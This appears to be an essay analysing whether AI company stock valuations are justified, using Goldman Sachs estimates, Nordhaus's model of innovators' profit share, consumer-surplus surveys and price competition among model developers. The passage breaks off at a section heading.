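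In November, Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang, two of the bank's market analysts, linked productivity to share prices more directly. According to *Is the market overestimating AI?* (Zhao, 2025), they reasoned that if AI doesn't permanently displace workers and profits stay a constant share of GDP, corporate profits also end up about 15% higher. The value of companies should then rise by the present value of those extra profits, which is less than 15% of what the companies are worth because the profits take years to arrive.

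With the same rates and ten-year build-up, the gain is about 12%. Atkeson and colleagues valued the American corporate sector at $81 trillion, and 12% of that is nearly $10 trillion. If the productivity gains started five years later, the figure would be just under $8 trillion. Both figures are slightly too high, since part of the $81 trillion already reflected hopes for AI.

Goldman Sachs's equity strategists had reached a similar percentage in 2023. They calculated that 1.5 extra percentage points of productivity growth would raise the growth of S&P 500 earnings per share from 4.9% to 5.4% a year over 20 years, and the fair value of the index by 9%. Under other productivity scenarios, fair value would rise by 5% to 14%. But a rise in interest rates of only 0.3 percentage points would cancel the 9% gain.

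That condition matters more now than it did in 2023. *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by October 2026 long-term interest rates in developed countries had risen about one percentage point since the start of the year. Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, blames this partly on government deficits and partly on borrowing for AI. That rise is more than three times the rise that would wipe out the benefit in the 2023 model, so AI could raise productivity as much as the bank expects and still leave the average share worth less.

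### What investors have already paid for

Wilson and Chang compare the $8 trillion with the rise in the market value of AI-related companies since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They put that rise at more than $19 trillion, the top of Briggs's range. Chip companies and private AI developers alone gained more than $8 trillion, and it is hard to attribute their gains to anything except AI.

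Goldman's analysts thought two mistakes could lead investors to overpay (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom*). In the fallacy of aggregation, investors value every company as if it will win, the error that Cornell and Damodaran found in earlier markets. In the fallacy of extrapolation, investors treat the high profits of the first few years as permanent, although competition usually erodes them.

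The gap grew in July 2026, when Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026) raised the baseline to about $9 trillion and the market gain to about $27 trillion, three times the baseline. On Wilson and Chang's reasoning, profits would have to end up about 45% higher, instead of 15%, to justify the whole gain. The autumn fall in share prices didn't close the gap. Even if AI companies had suffered the S&P 500's entire net loss of about $5 trillion, most of the $18 trillion gap would have remained.

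Wilson and Chang worry about an "earnings bubble", because the investment boom itself generates many of the profits that support share prices. They do not conclude that 2026 is a repeat of 1999. In the late 1990s profit margins fell while share prices rose, whereas in 2026 company earnings rose about as fast as share prices.

Open Magazine's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* reports that earnings at hyperscalers and AI infrastructure companies grew 54% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 and supplied around half of earnings growth in the S&P 500. Goldman Sachs expects US earnings growth to slow from 36% in 2026 to 11% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). Goldman analyst Jim Covello argued in the bank's *The AI Investment Boom* (2026) that semiconductor companies cannot remain the only beneficiaries, and that businesses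 buying AI, AI developers and hyperscalers have yet to show a return.

### Profits outside the estimate

Some of the $27 trillion probably reflects growth in the hyperscalers' older businesses. Excluding those businesses would narrow the gap, but it would not change the gains of the chip companies and developers, which had passed the baseline by November 2025.

According to investingLive, the baseline also leaves out cross-border profits, new profit pools, and any breakthrough to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the full range of mental work).

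Foreign profits are probably the largest of these omissions. The rest of the world produces almost three times as much as the United States. If AI raised output everywhere by the same percentage, and capital received the same share of it, the extra capital income abroad would have a present value of about $26 trillion. American AI firms would need to collect about two thirds of that to fill the $18 trillion gap. They will certainly collect some, but two thirds would leave only a third for foreign companies that use AI, foreign AI developers and foreign landlords. Poorer countries will also probably adopt the technology more slowly, which would reduce the total.

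Profits from new products are harder to estimate. A company that sells an AI companion or an AI-designed drug earns profits that no automation estimate includes. But customers have to pay for these products out of their incomes. If total income rises only 15%, much of their spending on new products replaces spending on old ones, and the sellers of the old products lose profits.

AI firms may also take profits that other companies already earn. teiss reports that an index of American software companies had fallen about 17% at one point in 2026, mainly because investors feared that new AI tools would cut the companies' revenue and margins. Taking existing profits could raise the value of AI firms well beyond the income that AI creates. But it would not make the market as a whole more valuable, and filling the gap this way would require other companies to lose $18 trillion of value. Profit margins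 at the other S&P 500 companies were flat in October 2026, so AI firms had not yet taken much from them as a group.

The estimate depends most on the assumption that profits stay a constant share of GDP. If profits are 10% of GDP and GDP rises 15%, profits also rise 15% as long as their share is unchanged. If the share also rises to 12%, profits rise 38%, most of the required 45%. Wilson and Chang report that the share has trended upward for some time and has recently risen sharply. They think investors are counting on a further rise and on AI companies receiving an unusually large part of it. Much of the increase would have to come out of wages, and in the extreme case of full automation, the constant-share assumption would fail completely.

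### What the spending implies

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 add up to $755 billion. Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that this spending will rise to $1.09 trillion in 2027.

These totals include some spending unrelated to AI and some outside the United States, and they omit private and foreign companies. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) adjusts for all of this and forecasts $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States, or 1.8% of US GDP. When Briggs wrote in October 2025 that the boom was not too big, this share was below 1%, compared with 2% to 5% in earlier technology booms. He now expects it to be 2.8% in 2028, within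 that range.

Shareholders have to pay for this investment out of the extra capital income. Axios' *Goldman bankers say the next AI boom is in the physical economy* (2026) reports Goldman's estimate that worldwide spending on AI infrastructure will total $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031. If the United States keeps its 58% share, it will account for about $4.4 trillion, nearly half of the $9 trillion baseline before discounting. The investment can still be profitable, but shareholders would keep much less than $9 trillion.

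Wachter and Wachter use current spending to infer how much more productive AI must have become, assuming that managers invest only as much as they expect to be worthwhile.

First they estimate how much capital the five firms had before the boom. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what wore out, and a quarter wears out each year, the firms owned $620 billion of it. In the model, the amount of capital worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity jumps by a factor x, the firms want 620x billion dollars of capital. After a year's wear they have $465 billion left, so they must buy the difference and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Their actual and expected spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, which gives

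(620x − 465) + 3 × 0.25 × 620x = 2,452

Solving for x gives about 2.7. AI made up about 3% of output before the boom, so multiplying its output by 2.7 adds roughly 5% to GDP.

The model allows two further jumps, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each as large as the first and each with a probability of 50%. Wachter and Wachter chose that probability because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and did not estimate it.

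| Further jumps | Probability | AI share of output | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI capital | Yearly return at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% | $1.8 trillion | $0.26 trillion |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% | $4.7 trillion | $0.71 trillion |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | $12.8 trillion | $1.92 trillion |

The last column shows something closer to free cash flow for each scenario. The model assumes that investors require a return of 15% a year on AI capital after inflation. The column applies that rate to each scenario's capital, after replacement of worn-out equipment. At an r − g of 5%, these returns would support market values of about $5 trillion, $14 trillion and $38 trillion. Only the scenario with two further jumps would support the $27 trillion that AI companies had gained by July. Investors who insisted on 15% forever would pay much less, no more than the cost of the capital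 itself.

The calculation assumes that the last dollar invested only just breaks even, so AI firms could be worth more than this if they earned more than the required return. Investors plainly expect higher returns, since they had raised the value of AI companies by $27 trillion when total AI investment since 2022 was on track to reach only $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026. The investment data cannot show whether they are right.

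### Can managers be wrong?

The 2.7 is the jump managers believe has happened. Wachter and Wachter point out that managers can also be too optimistic, as they were when telecommunications companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s.

Firms might also overinvest as a group even if each manager is reasonable, because in a race where the winner takes most of the market, every firm may build as if it will win. Wachter and Wachter check this by supposing that each of the five firms expects to be the only survivor. Amazon's spending then implies that productivity will double, and Oracle's implies that it will increase sixfold. The implied increase is large for every firm, so the race alone does not explain the spending. Most of the firms would still be disappointed, because only one can be the sole survivor.

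The true jump could also be larger than 2.7, if firms invest less than the technology justifies because their managers are cautious or because they hold back capacity to keep prices high.

For the years after 2030, the model relies on investors' judgment instead of managers'. The dividends of the S&P 500 were 1.06% of its price in May 2026. If investors require a real return of about 8%, dividends must grow about 7% a year forever to make up the difference. A 4% chance each year of another 2.7-fold jump would produce that growth on average. This step assumes that share prices are correct, so it cannot test whether they are. If investors required a return of only 5%, dividends would need to grow only about 4% a year. Leaving out share buybacks also makes the implied growth look higher than it is.

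The model's results for interest rates and risk are more relevant to the ceiling. In an AI boom, people expect to be richer later and save less today, which raises interest rates. Shares also pay off most in the scenarios where everyone is rich and an extra dollar is worth least, so investors demand a larger extra return over safe bonds, called the equity premium, to hold them. When AI makes up almost the whole economy and investors are moderately averse to risk, the safe interest rate rises by about half a percentage point and the equity premium by about three points. For the AI sizes in the table, the premium rises by 0.03 to 0.6 points.

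The higher discount rate offsets the benefit of faster growth. In every scenario, a claim on all future consumption is worth 49.5 times a year's consumption, because r rises as much as expected growth does. The offset is exact because of an assumption about how willing people are to move spending between years, and it would be partial under other assumptions. Still, it weakens Huang's argument that a much larger world economy would lift the ceiling. If r and g rise together, V can rise only if output itself grows or AI firms capture more of it.

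### How much has appeared so far

To make a task-based estimate, an economist lists the tasks that make up people's work, estimates which ones AI can do and how much it saves on each, and adds up the savings, weighted by each task's share of the economy. This method doesn't rely on managers or investors. Wachter and Wachter cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. If profits rose by 0.7% instead of 15%, the $8 trillion would shrink to less than $0.4 trillion.

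Acemoglu was writing about the AI of 2024, and models can now carry out much longer jobs. But Wachter and Wachter find that task-based studies with more recent data also imply far smaller gains than the level of investment implies. The bank's 15% figure is also based on automating tasks, so the method alone doesn't explain a twentyfold difference. Most of the difference must come from how many tasks each forecaster expects AI to take over within ten years, and how much money they expect that to save.

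Productivity data to late 2026 are closer to Acemoglu's number. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, finds no effect of AI in the San Francisco Fed's measure of total factor productivity, which adjusts for how intensively firms use workers and machines. Inflation-adjusted revenue per worker is rising at the seven largest technology companies but flat across the rest of the S&P 500. Slok concludes that AI has brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology.

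The effect on GDP is also small. Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) puts AI's net contribution to US growth at about 0.1 percentage points. Wachter and Wachter cite a much higher estimate, that AI investment accounted for a fifth of the 2.2% growth in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. Imports may explain much of the difference, because a data centre full of foreign chips adds far more to investment than to domestic output. Neither figure shows that AI has made its users more productive, since building a data centre raises GDP even if nobody uses it.

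Rising share prices also added to growth. The bank estimates that consumers who felt richer because of AI shares raised their spending by 0.25% of GDP over the year to October 2026. So anyone who cites strong growth to justify the share prices is partly citing an effect of those prices.

Most companies may not have used AI enough yet to raise their profits. *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* reports that the median company in one index of business spending paid $12 per employee per month for AI in July 2026, up from $5 in January. The top tenth paid $650. Only 2% of S&P 500 companies quantified AI's effect on their earnings, and those that quantified productivity gains of any kind did not have significantly faster earnings growth than the rest. Hatzius still expects the investment to raise productivity and profits. Slok thinks turning cheap intelligence into higher margins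 may be harder than it sounds, since business depends mostly on judgment.

Earnings over the next few years will show which is closer. The bank expects productivity gains from AI to add 0.4 percentage points to the growth of S&P 500 earnings per share in 2026 and 1.5 points in 2027, according to NeoFeed. If AI kept adding 1.5 points a year for a decade, profits would be about 16% higher, roughly what Wilson and Chang's baseline assumes. A 45% rise over the same period would take about 3.8 points a year.

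## What fraction of the benefit of an innovation do innovators usually keep?

Goldman Sachs assumed that owners of capital would receive a fixed share of what AI adds to output. Records of earlier technologies show how businesses and their customers divided such gains. An innovation's appropriability is the fraction of its total benefit that the innovating firm keeps as profit. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated it at 2.2% for the United States between 1948 and 2001.

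Most of the benefit that innovators don't keep reaches buyers as lower prices. Suppose every maker of a machine part spends $10 to make it, and competition keeps the price at $10. One firm finds a way to make it for $6. At first it can charge $9.99 and keep almost the whole saving. Then a rival learns to make the part for $7, and the innovator has to charge less than $7. Once everyone can make it for $6, the price falls to about $6, and buyers save $4 on every part from then on.

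Patents, secrecy and a head start slow this process but rarely stop it. Harford (2015) recounts in *It's tough turning ideas into gold* that Venice forbade its glassmakers to leave on pain of death. Some left anyway, because a glass monopoly in a distant city was worth the risk.

### Nordhaus's model

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, starts from the same situation. The old cost of production is C₀, and competition holds the price at that level. An innovation lowers the cost to C₁, and the innovator sets a new price between the two:

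P₁ = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁)

Here α is the share of the saving that the innovator keeps in the first year. If α is 7%, the price of the part falls from $10 to $6.28. The innovator earns 28 cents on each part and buyers save $3.72.

The innovator's share then shrinks as patents expire, rivals copy the idea and better products appear. Nordhaus assumes it shrinks at a constant rate λ, so after t years the innovator keeps αe^(−λt) of the saving. If λ is 20% a year, the 28 cents fall to 10 cents after five years and 4 cents after ten.

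Real industries innovate continuously, so at any moment they earn a little from many past improvements. If productivity grows at a steady rate h, the profits from all of them add up to a margin over cost of

μ = αh/(λ − h)

With α at 7% and λ at 20%, the margin is 0.37% when productivity grows 1% a year and 0.78% when it grows 2%. Faster innovation should therefore bring higher profits, and α can be inferred from the strength of that relationship.

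Nordhaus used official data on American businesses outside farming to compare the growth of total factor productivity with a profit margin, defined as all income from property divided by total costs. Eight versions of the comparison, some with yearly figures and some with ten-year averages, gave values of α between 5.9% and 10.4%, and he took 7% as his central estimate. He could not also estimate λ from the data, so he assumed 20%, which fits studies of how long firms keep renewing their patents.

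He counts only profits above the normal return, which is what investors require for putting up money and bearing risk. He calls these Schumpeterian profits, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, and estimates that they made up 3.8% of corporate profits over the period.

To get from 7% in the first year to a share of the total benefit, one has to compare two streams of money. The benefit to society lasts and grows with the economy, while the innovator's part of it erodes. With a discount rate r and a growth rate g, the present values of the two streams have the ratio

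lifetime share = α × (r − g)/(r − g + λ)

With Nordhaus's discount rate of 10% and growth rate of 3%, the formula gives 7% × 7/27, or 1.8%. His own figure is 2.2%, and his estimates range from 1.3% to 3.3%. He doesn't print the formula behind the 2.2%, but small changes in method would account for the difference. Leaving out growth, for instance, gives 2.3%. Harford quotes him as finding 3.7%.

Innovators keep so little in large part because their share erodes. At these rates, even an innovator that began with the entire benefit would keep only 26% of it over time.

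### The alchemist fallacy

Nordhaus used his estimate to check whether profits from innovation could justify the share prices of the late 1990s. He took the "new economy" of computers, software and communications to be 5% of a $10 trillion economy, or $500 billion of output. If its productivity suddenly began growing 15% a year at no extra cost, it would create about $75 billion of new benefit in the first year and add more every year after that. If firms kept 90% of these gains and lost little of that to imitators, their value would rise by $5.8 trillion at a 10% discount rate, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000.

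If firms instead kept 7%, their value would rise by $410 billion. That estimate is still too high because it assumes the first-year share lasts. Scaling the $5.8 trillion to a lifetime share of 2.2% gives about $140 billion.

Nordhaus's example is imprecise, because in a footnote he describes the firms as keeping half of the gains instead of 90%. If the $5.8 trillion is based on their keeping half, a 7% share would be worth about $810 billion. Even then, profits from innovation would explain only about a seventh of what investors had added to the price of these companies.

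In a revised version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus attributed the dot-com bubble to a mistake he named after the alchemists. They hoped to grow rich by turning lead into gold, but an easy method would have made gold as cheap as lead. Harford points out that something similar happened to glass. Natural glass from the Sahara was once precious enough for Tutankhamun's jewellery, and people now throw glass bottles away.

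An AI investor would make the same mistake by valuing a model's work at the wages of the people who do it today. If an AI system can draft a contract for 50 cents, and several developers sell such systems, customers will not keep paying $500.

Nordhaus expected new-economy firms to keep even less of the benefit of their innovations than the average innovator, because the industry was easy to enter, so imitators followed quickly, and because information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. A trained AI model is also cheap to copy, although its developer can keep the parameters secret and sell only the model's answers.

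In Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004), the economist Don Boudreaux calculates that society pays innovators $2.20 for every $100 of benefit. He repeats Nordhaus's suggestion that people innovate despite such small rewards because they are too optimistic. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles*, suggests that such optimism may be useful. Companies underfund research because most of its benefit goes to others, and a stock market mania can make up some of the shortfall. A boom could therefore be a bad investment for shareholders and still leave everyone else better off.

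### How far to trust the 2%

The economist Arnold Kling (Econlib, 2004) could not follow how Nordhaus arrived at 2.2% and wanted a range instead of a single figure. But he was not surprised that the number was small, because corporate profits were only 10% to 15% of GDP, and much of that was the return on ordinary buildings and machines.

Nordhaus's range covers only the differences between his own regressions. A deeper problem is that he infers innovators' profits from the movement of all profits. If a company dominates its market for decades and earns the same high margin in good and bad years for innovation, his method counts that margin as normal profit, which would make the estimate too low. But profits and measured productivity also rise together in an economic boom, even without any innovation, which would make the estimate too high. Nordhaus abandoned a version of the model that followed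 profits from year to year because of this effect of booms.

The assumed erosion rate, λ, hardly changes the estimate of innovators' lifetime share. If λ is 40% instead of 20%, the same data imply that innovators start with about 17% of the benefit instead of about 8%, but they also lose it faster.

The estimate is also an average over very different industries. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), nobody profits much from a better weather forecast, whereas patents let drug companies keep a large part of the gains from a new medicine. AI firms could keep much more or much less than the average.

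Later research seems at first to contradict Nordhaus. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, by Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, uses data on American firms up to 2015. It finds that an extra dollar of research brings society about four times as much as it brings the firm, up from three times in earlier data. Firms would then receive about a quarter of the benefit, more than ten times Nordhaus's figure.

Estimates differ mostly because studies count different things. Suppose a firm spends $100 million on research that produces $40 million a year in total benefits, and the firm receives $10 million of that, or 25%. If investors require a 10% annual return, the whole $10 million is a normal return, so the firm's Schumpeterian profit is zero.

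Nordhaus's narrower measure is more useful for understanding share prices. The firm in the example is worth $100 million, which is what its owners put in. A company can be worth much more than its owners put in only if investors expect it to earn more than the normal return. Owners of capital could also receive 40% of the output that AI adds while innovators keep only a few percent of the benefit, because much of the 40% would be the normal return on additional buildings and machines.

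Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, use a different method and get a result compatible with a low share. They compare the annual cost of all American research, about 2.7% of GDP, with the permanent rise in output that follows from each year of research, about 1.8%. At a discount rate of 5%, that rise is worth 36% of a year's output, or 13 times the cost. If the people who paid for the research just got their money back with a normal return, they would receive about a thirteenth of the benefit, and none of it would be Schumpeterian profit. The ratio of benefit to cost falls when Jones and Summers allow for slow adoption and for the new equipment that many innovations need, but the benefit is still several times the cost.

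### Have large technology companies changed the ratio?

Nordhaus's data end in 2001, when Google, Amazon and Apple were far smaller than they are now. American corporate profits rose from 7.2% of national income in 1980 to 11.7% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios's *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026).

That rise is large compared with the profits Nordhaus measured, which were about 0.6% of output. If all of the extra 4.5 percentage points were profit from innovation, and the total benefit of innovation were unchanged as a share of output, innovators would now keep about 19% of the benefit. This assumption is extreme because profits can also grow at the expense of wages without any innovation, and the share of income going to employees fell from 58% to 51.4% over the same period. Still, the calculation means that a share well above 2% is possible today, and that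 20% is a reasonable upper case.

Early evidence on AI developers suggests that their profits erode much faster than 20% a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies can switch between models from most developers. The typical leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and about 96% within a year, mostly to newer models from rivals.

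A developer can also release new models, so its overall position lasts longer than any one product. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries from one model to the next loses value at a rate equivalent to a λ of 0.5 to 0.7 a year. With a first-year share of 7%, Nordhaus's formula then gives a lifetime share of 0.6% to 0.9%. To keep 2.2% over the lifetime, developers would need a first-year share of 18% to 24%.

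Customers on OpenRouter switch more easily than most, and large companies with long contracts and tested software probably switch more slowly. The market was growing so fast that a typical leading model still on sale after a year earned about as much as before, despite its much smaller market share.

### What users get from generative AI

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates the consumer surplus from generative AI for American adults who use tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Consumer surplus is the benefit that goes to consumers, measured as the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it.

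They asked each person whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for one sum, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse at each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value of a month's access. Multiplying that by the number of users and by twelve gives the yearly total.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
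| Average value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Nguyen's page *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the same measure, puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, but the average value per user had fallen slightly.

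Consumers paid far less than this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the 2025 surplus with a forecast that generative AI would earn $14.2 billion from consumers worldwide that year. Even if Americans had paid all of it, sellers would have collected only 11% of the surplus and revenue combined. In a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated a surplus of $97 billion and American revenue of about $7 billion for 2024. Collis concludes from these figures, in a set of slides, that about 93% of the gains went to consumers.

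The sellers' 7% to 11% is revenue, and they have to pay for computing and staff out of it. OpenAI and Anthropic both spent more than they took in during 2025, so measured by profit, their share of the benefit was negative.

These numbers are rough. Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people often answer differently when real money is involved. The average also depends heavily on a minority who value AI very highly. About 12% of users would not give up every AI tool for a month even for $500, while half would have done so for less than $12. The survey also leaves out what AI is worth to companies, which pay for much of the developers' output.

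The question asks people to value the loss of all AI tools at once, but a developer can charge only for its own tool's advantage over the next best one, which helps explain why sellers collect so little. A user who would want $100 to give up AI for a month might want only $5 to switch from ChatGPT to Gemini. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of different tools, which suggests that many people see them as close substitutes.

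### What different shares would mean for AI firms

Suppose the whole world gets the 15% gain in output that Goldman Sachs expects for the United States, and the gain builds up over ten years. With world GDP at $118 trillion in 2025 and the same growth and discount rates as before (4% and 9%), the extra output has a present value of about $300 trillion.

| Lifetime share kept | How innovators could reach it | Value above invested capital |
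|---|---|---|
| 2% | They do about as well as the average in Nordhaus's data | $6 trillion |
| 7% | They keep Nordhaus's first-year share and never lose it | $21 trillion |
| 20% | They start with the entire benefit and lose 20% of it a year | $60 trillion |

AI companies had gained $27 trillion in market value by July 2026. To justify that gain, minus the roughly $1.8 trillion invested in AI, they would need to keep about 8% of the benefit. If the full $5 trillion fall in share prices since then came from AI companies, they would need to keep about 7%. Investors are therefore counting on AI companies to keep three to four times the historical share, even if AI raises output by 15% everywhere.

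The true requirement is probably higher, because Nordhaus measured the profits of all businesses, including those that only use an innovation. His 2% would have to cover the profits of banks and retailers that use AI as well as those of the developers, chipmakers and hyperscalers that supply it.

If the benefits were smaller, AI firms would have to keep a much larger share of them to justify their July gain. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will make American GDP 1.5% higher by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. If the whole world followed that path, the extra output would be worth about $48 trillion today, and AI firms would have to keep roughly half of it. The projection relies on limited data about AI's first effects, and models have improved a great deal since September 2025. But if AI firms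 kept the historical share of 2%, the total benefit would have to be worth about $1,300 trillion to justify the gain, more than four times what Goldman's 15% implies for the whole world.

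## Will competition keep AI firms' profits down?

Competition is the main reason innovators keep so little of the benefit they create. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, Krugman (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that AI will speed up growth and shift income from workers to owners of capital, so that total profits rise quickly. Even then, the high valuations of today's leading AI companies would make sense only if those companies captured the profits, which Krugman thinks is very doubtful.

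Competitive pressure varies along the supply chain. Chipmakers sell to cloud companies, which rent computers to AI developers. The developers then sell to software firms and other businesses. The captured share θ covers all the AI firms in this chain, so competition between developers lowers θ if the money they lose goes to customers, but not if it goes to Nvidia.

### Where a dollar of AI spending goes

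In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure, including the computing it used to develop new models, according to figures from the research firm Sacra. Staff and other costs took most of the rest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an adjusted operating margin of 15%, or 15 cents of profit per dollar of revenue. That figure excludes share-based pay and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. With those included, Anthropic lost 3 cents per dollar.

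Cape Fear Advisors (2026) notes in *Anthropic, First Read* that Anthropic's revenue includes the fees that cloud marketplaces keep, so part of each dollar of that revenue may go to the marketplaces as well.

The 58 cents go to the owners of data centres, who spend them on chips, buildings, electricity and interest. Suppose, as a guess, that 35 of those cents eventually pay for Nvidia's chips. At its latest margins, Nvidia would keep 23 cents as operating profit, spend 3 cents on research and administration, and pay 9 cents to the companies that manufacture its chips and memory. Nvidia would still earn more than Anthropic's adjusted 15 cents if at least 23 cents of the dollar were spent on its products. Anthropic also rents chips designed by Google and Amazon, which keep the profit on those.

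| Company | Place in the chain | Quarterly revenue | Operating profit | Profit per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67 cents |
| Anthropic | AI developer | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3 cents |
| OpenAI | AI developer | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion | −109 cents |

Nvidia's figures are for the quarter to 25 October 2026, and the developers' are for the quarter to 30 September. OpenAI's loss excludes share-based pay, which was $2.6 billion according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

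Nvidia's profit was almost three times the two developers' combined revenue, so the developers' customers can't have paid for most of it. It came mainly from the investment boom, which is why Wilson and Chang warned of an "earnings bubble". Hyperscalers alone bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). In *bubbel trubbel* (2026), a conversation with the economists Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman, Krugman observes that the established companies' cash flow no longer covers their investment, and Bernstein worries about how much they now borrow.

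### Why price tends towards running cost

Suppose two developers have equally good models, and each spends $4 on computing to produce a million tokens, the word fragments that developers bill by. Both would like to charge $10, but if customers can switch easily, they will undercut each other until the price reaches $4.

The price war continues even if each firm has spent a billion dollars training its model, because that money is spent whatever they charge, and a sale at $4.10 is better than no sale. The price ends up covering the cost of running the model and none of the cost of creating it.

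Economists call this result the Bertrand paradox. It rarely occurs in pure form, but Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that selling a model's answers fits its conditions unusually well. At least three developers have kept up with the frontier (the most capable models). They have similar costs, can serve customers almost anywhere and can change prices at any time. Customers can use routing software to send requests to whichever developer they prefer.

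Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, describe switching between models as a configuration change. They contrast this with Facebook, which people find hard to leave because their friends are there. Furman drew a similar contrast with Google, which ended up with 90% of the search market. He said that if a customer complains to Claude about its price, Claude will suggest trying ChatGPT and provide a file to take there, with instructions for uploading it.

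Share prices once seemed to allow for this competition. In *Who will actually profit from the AI boom?*, Smith (2025) pointed out that AI companies' shares sold for high but not extraordinary multiples of their earnings, and that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic were together worth less than $1 trillion. He attributed this to investors expecting competition to eliminate much of the profit. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were worth about $3 trillion. Either investors now expect weaker competition, or they expect so much AI use that even thin profit margins would make the companies worth trillions.

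Narayanan and Kapur don't think developers can make up for low margins by selling more. They calculate that at a net margin of 5%, developers would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year to recoup $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment over five years, and the upper figure is a quarter of world GDP. This overstates the revenue needed, because companies normally subtract part of their equipment's cost each year before they report net profit. A firm with a 5% net margin has therefore already recovered that year's share of its investment. The argument about price competition doesn't depend on this calculation, though.

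### How open-weight models limit prices

Even if the leading developers avoided a price war, customers could still turn to open-weight models. Any cloud company can download one and rent it out without paying for the research. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare MiniMax M2.5, then the most used Chinese model, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25, about 22 times as much.

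Both models date from early 2026, but the price gap has remained large. In August, Baker (2026), in *The Silicon Valley-Chinese AI Football Game is Tied 28-28*, wrote that Chinese developers typically charged less than a fifth of the American price, and often less than a tenth. In November, Baker (2026), in *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, gave prices of $10 to $40 for leading American models and $0.28 to $6 for leading Chinese ones. These figures are rough because he took them from an answer by Google's Gemini chatbot.

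Baker concludes that AI is too cheap to support trillion-dollar companies. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer small models at about 50 cents per million output tokens. To take in $500 billion a year at that price, they would have to sell a billion billion tokens, enough for about 75 trillion twenty-page papers.

The calculation leaves out what customers pay for input, the text a model reads. Baker considers input minor, but AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, read much more than they write. In an analysis by the financial data company PitchBook (2026), a typical agent task has 60,000 tokens of input and 12,000 of output. At the midpoints of Baker's price ranges for American models, the input and the output would each cost the customer 30 cents. Counting input could therefore halve the number of papers, though the number would still be enormous.

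A better objection is that customers care about the cost of a finished task, not of a token. PitchBook's analysis points out that if a model succeeds with probability p on each try, it needs 1/p tries on average, so

cost per completed task = cost per try / p

At the midpoints of Baker's ranges, PitchBook's typical task costs about 60 cents per try with an American model and 10 cents with a Chinese one. Suppose the American model succeeds 90% of the time and the Chinese model 60%. Each completed task then costs about 67 cents with the American model and 17 cents with the Chinese one, so the Chinese model is still about a quarter of the price.

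But someone usually has to check the work. If checking takes $5 of an employee's time per try, a completed task costs $6.22 with the American model and $8.50 with the Chinese one. The American developer could raise its price to $2.65 per try, more than four times the current price, before switching would save the customer money.

Now suppose a new Chinese model succeeds 85% of the time at the same price. The most the American developer can charge falls from $2.65 to 40 cents. The success rates and the cost of checking are invented, but the example shows how Baker's price gap can exist alongside large sales of expensive models, and why a developer could lose most of its pricing power even while its model is still the better one.

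### How fast rivals catch up

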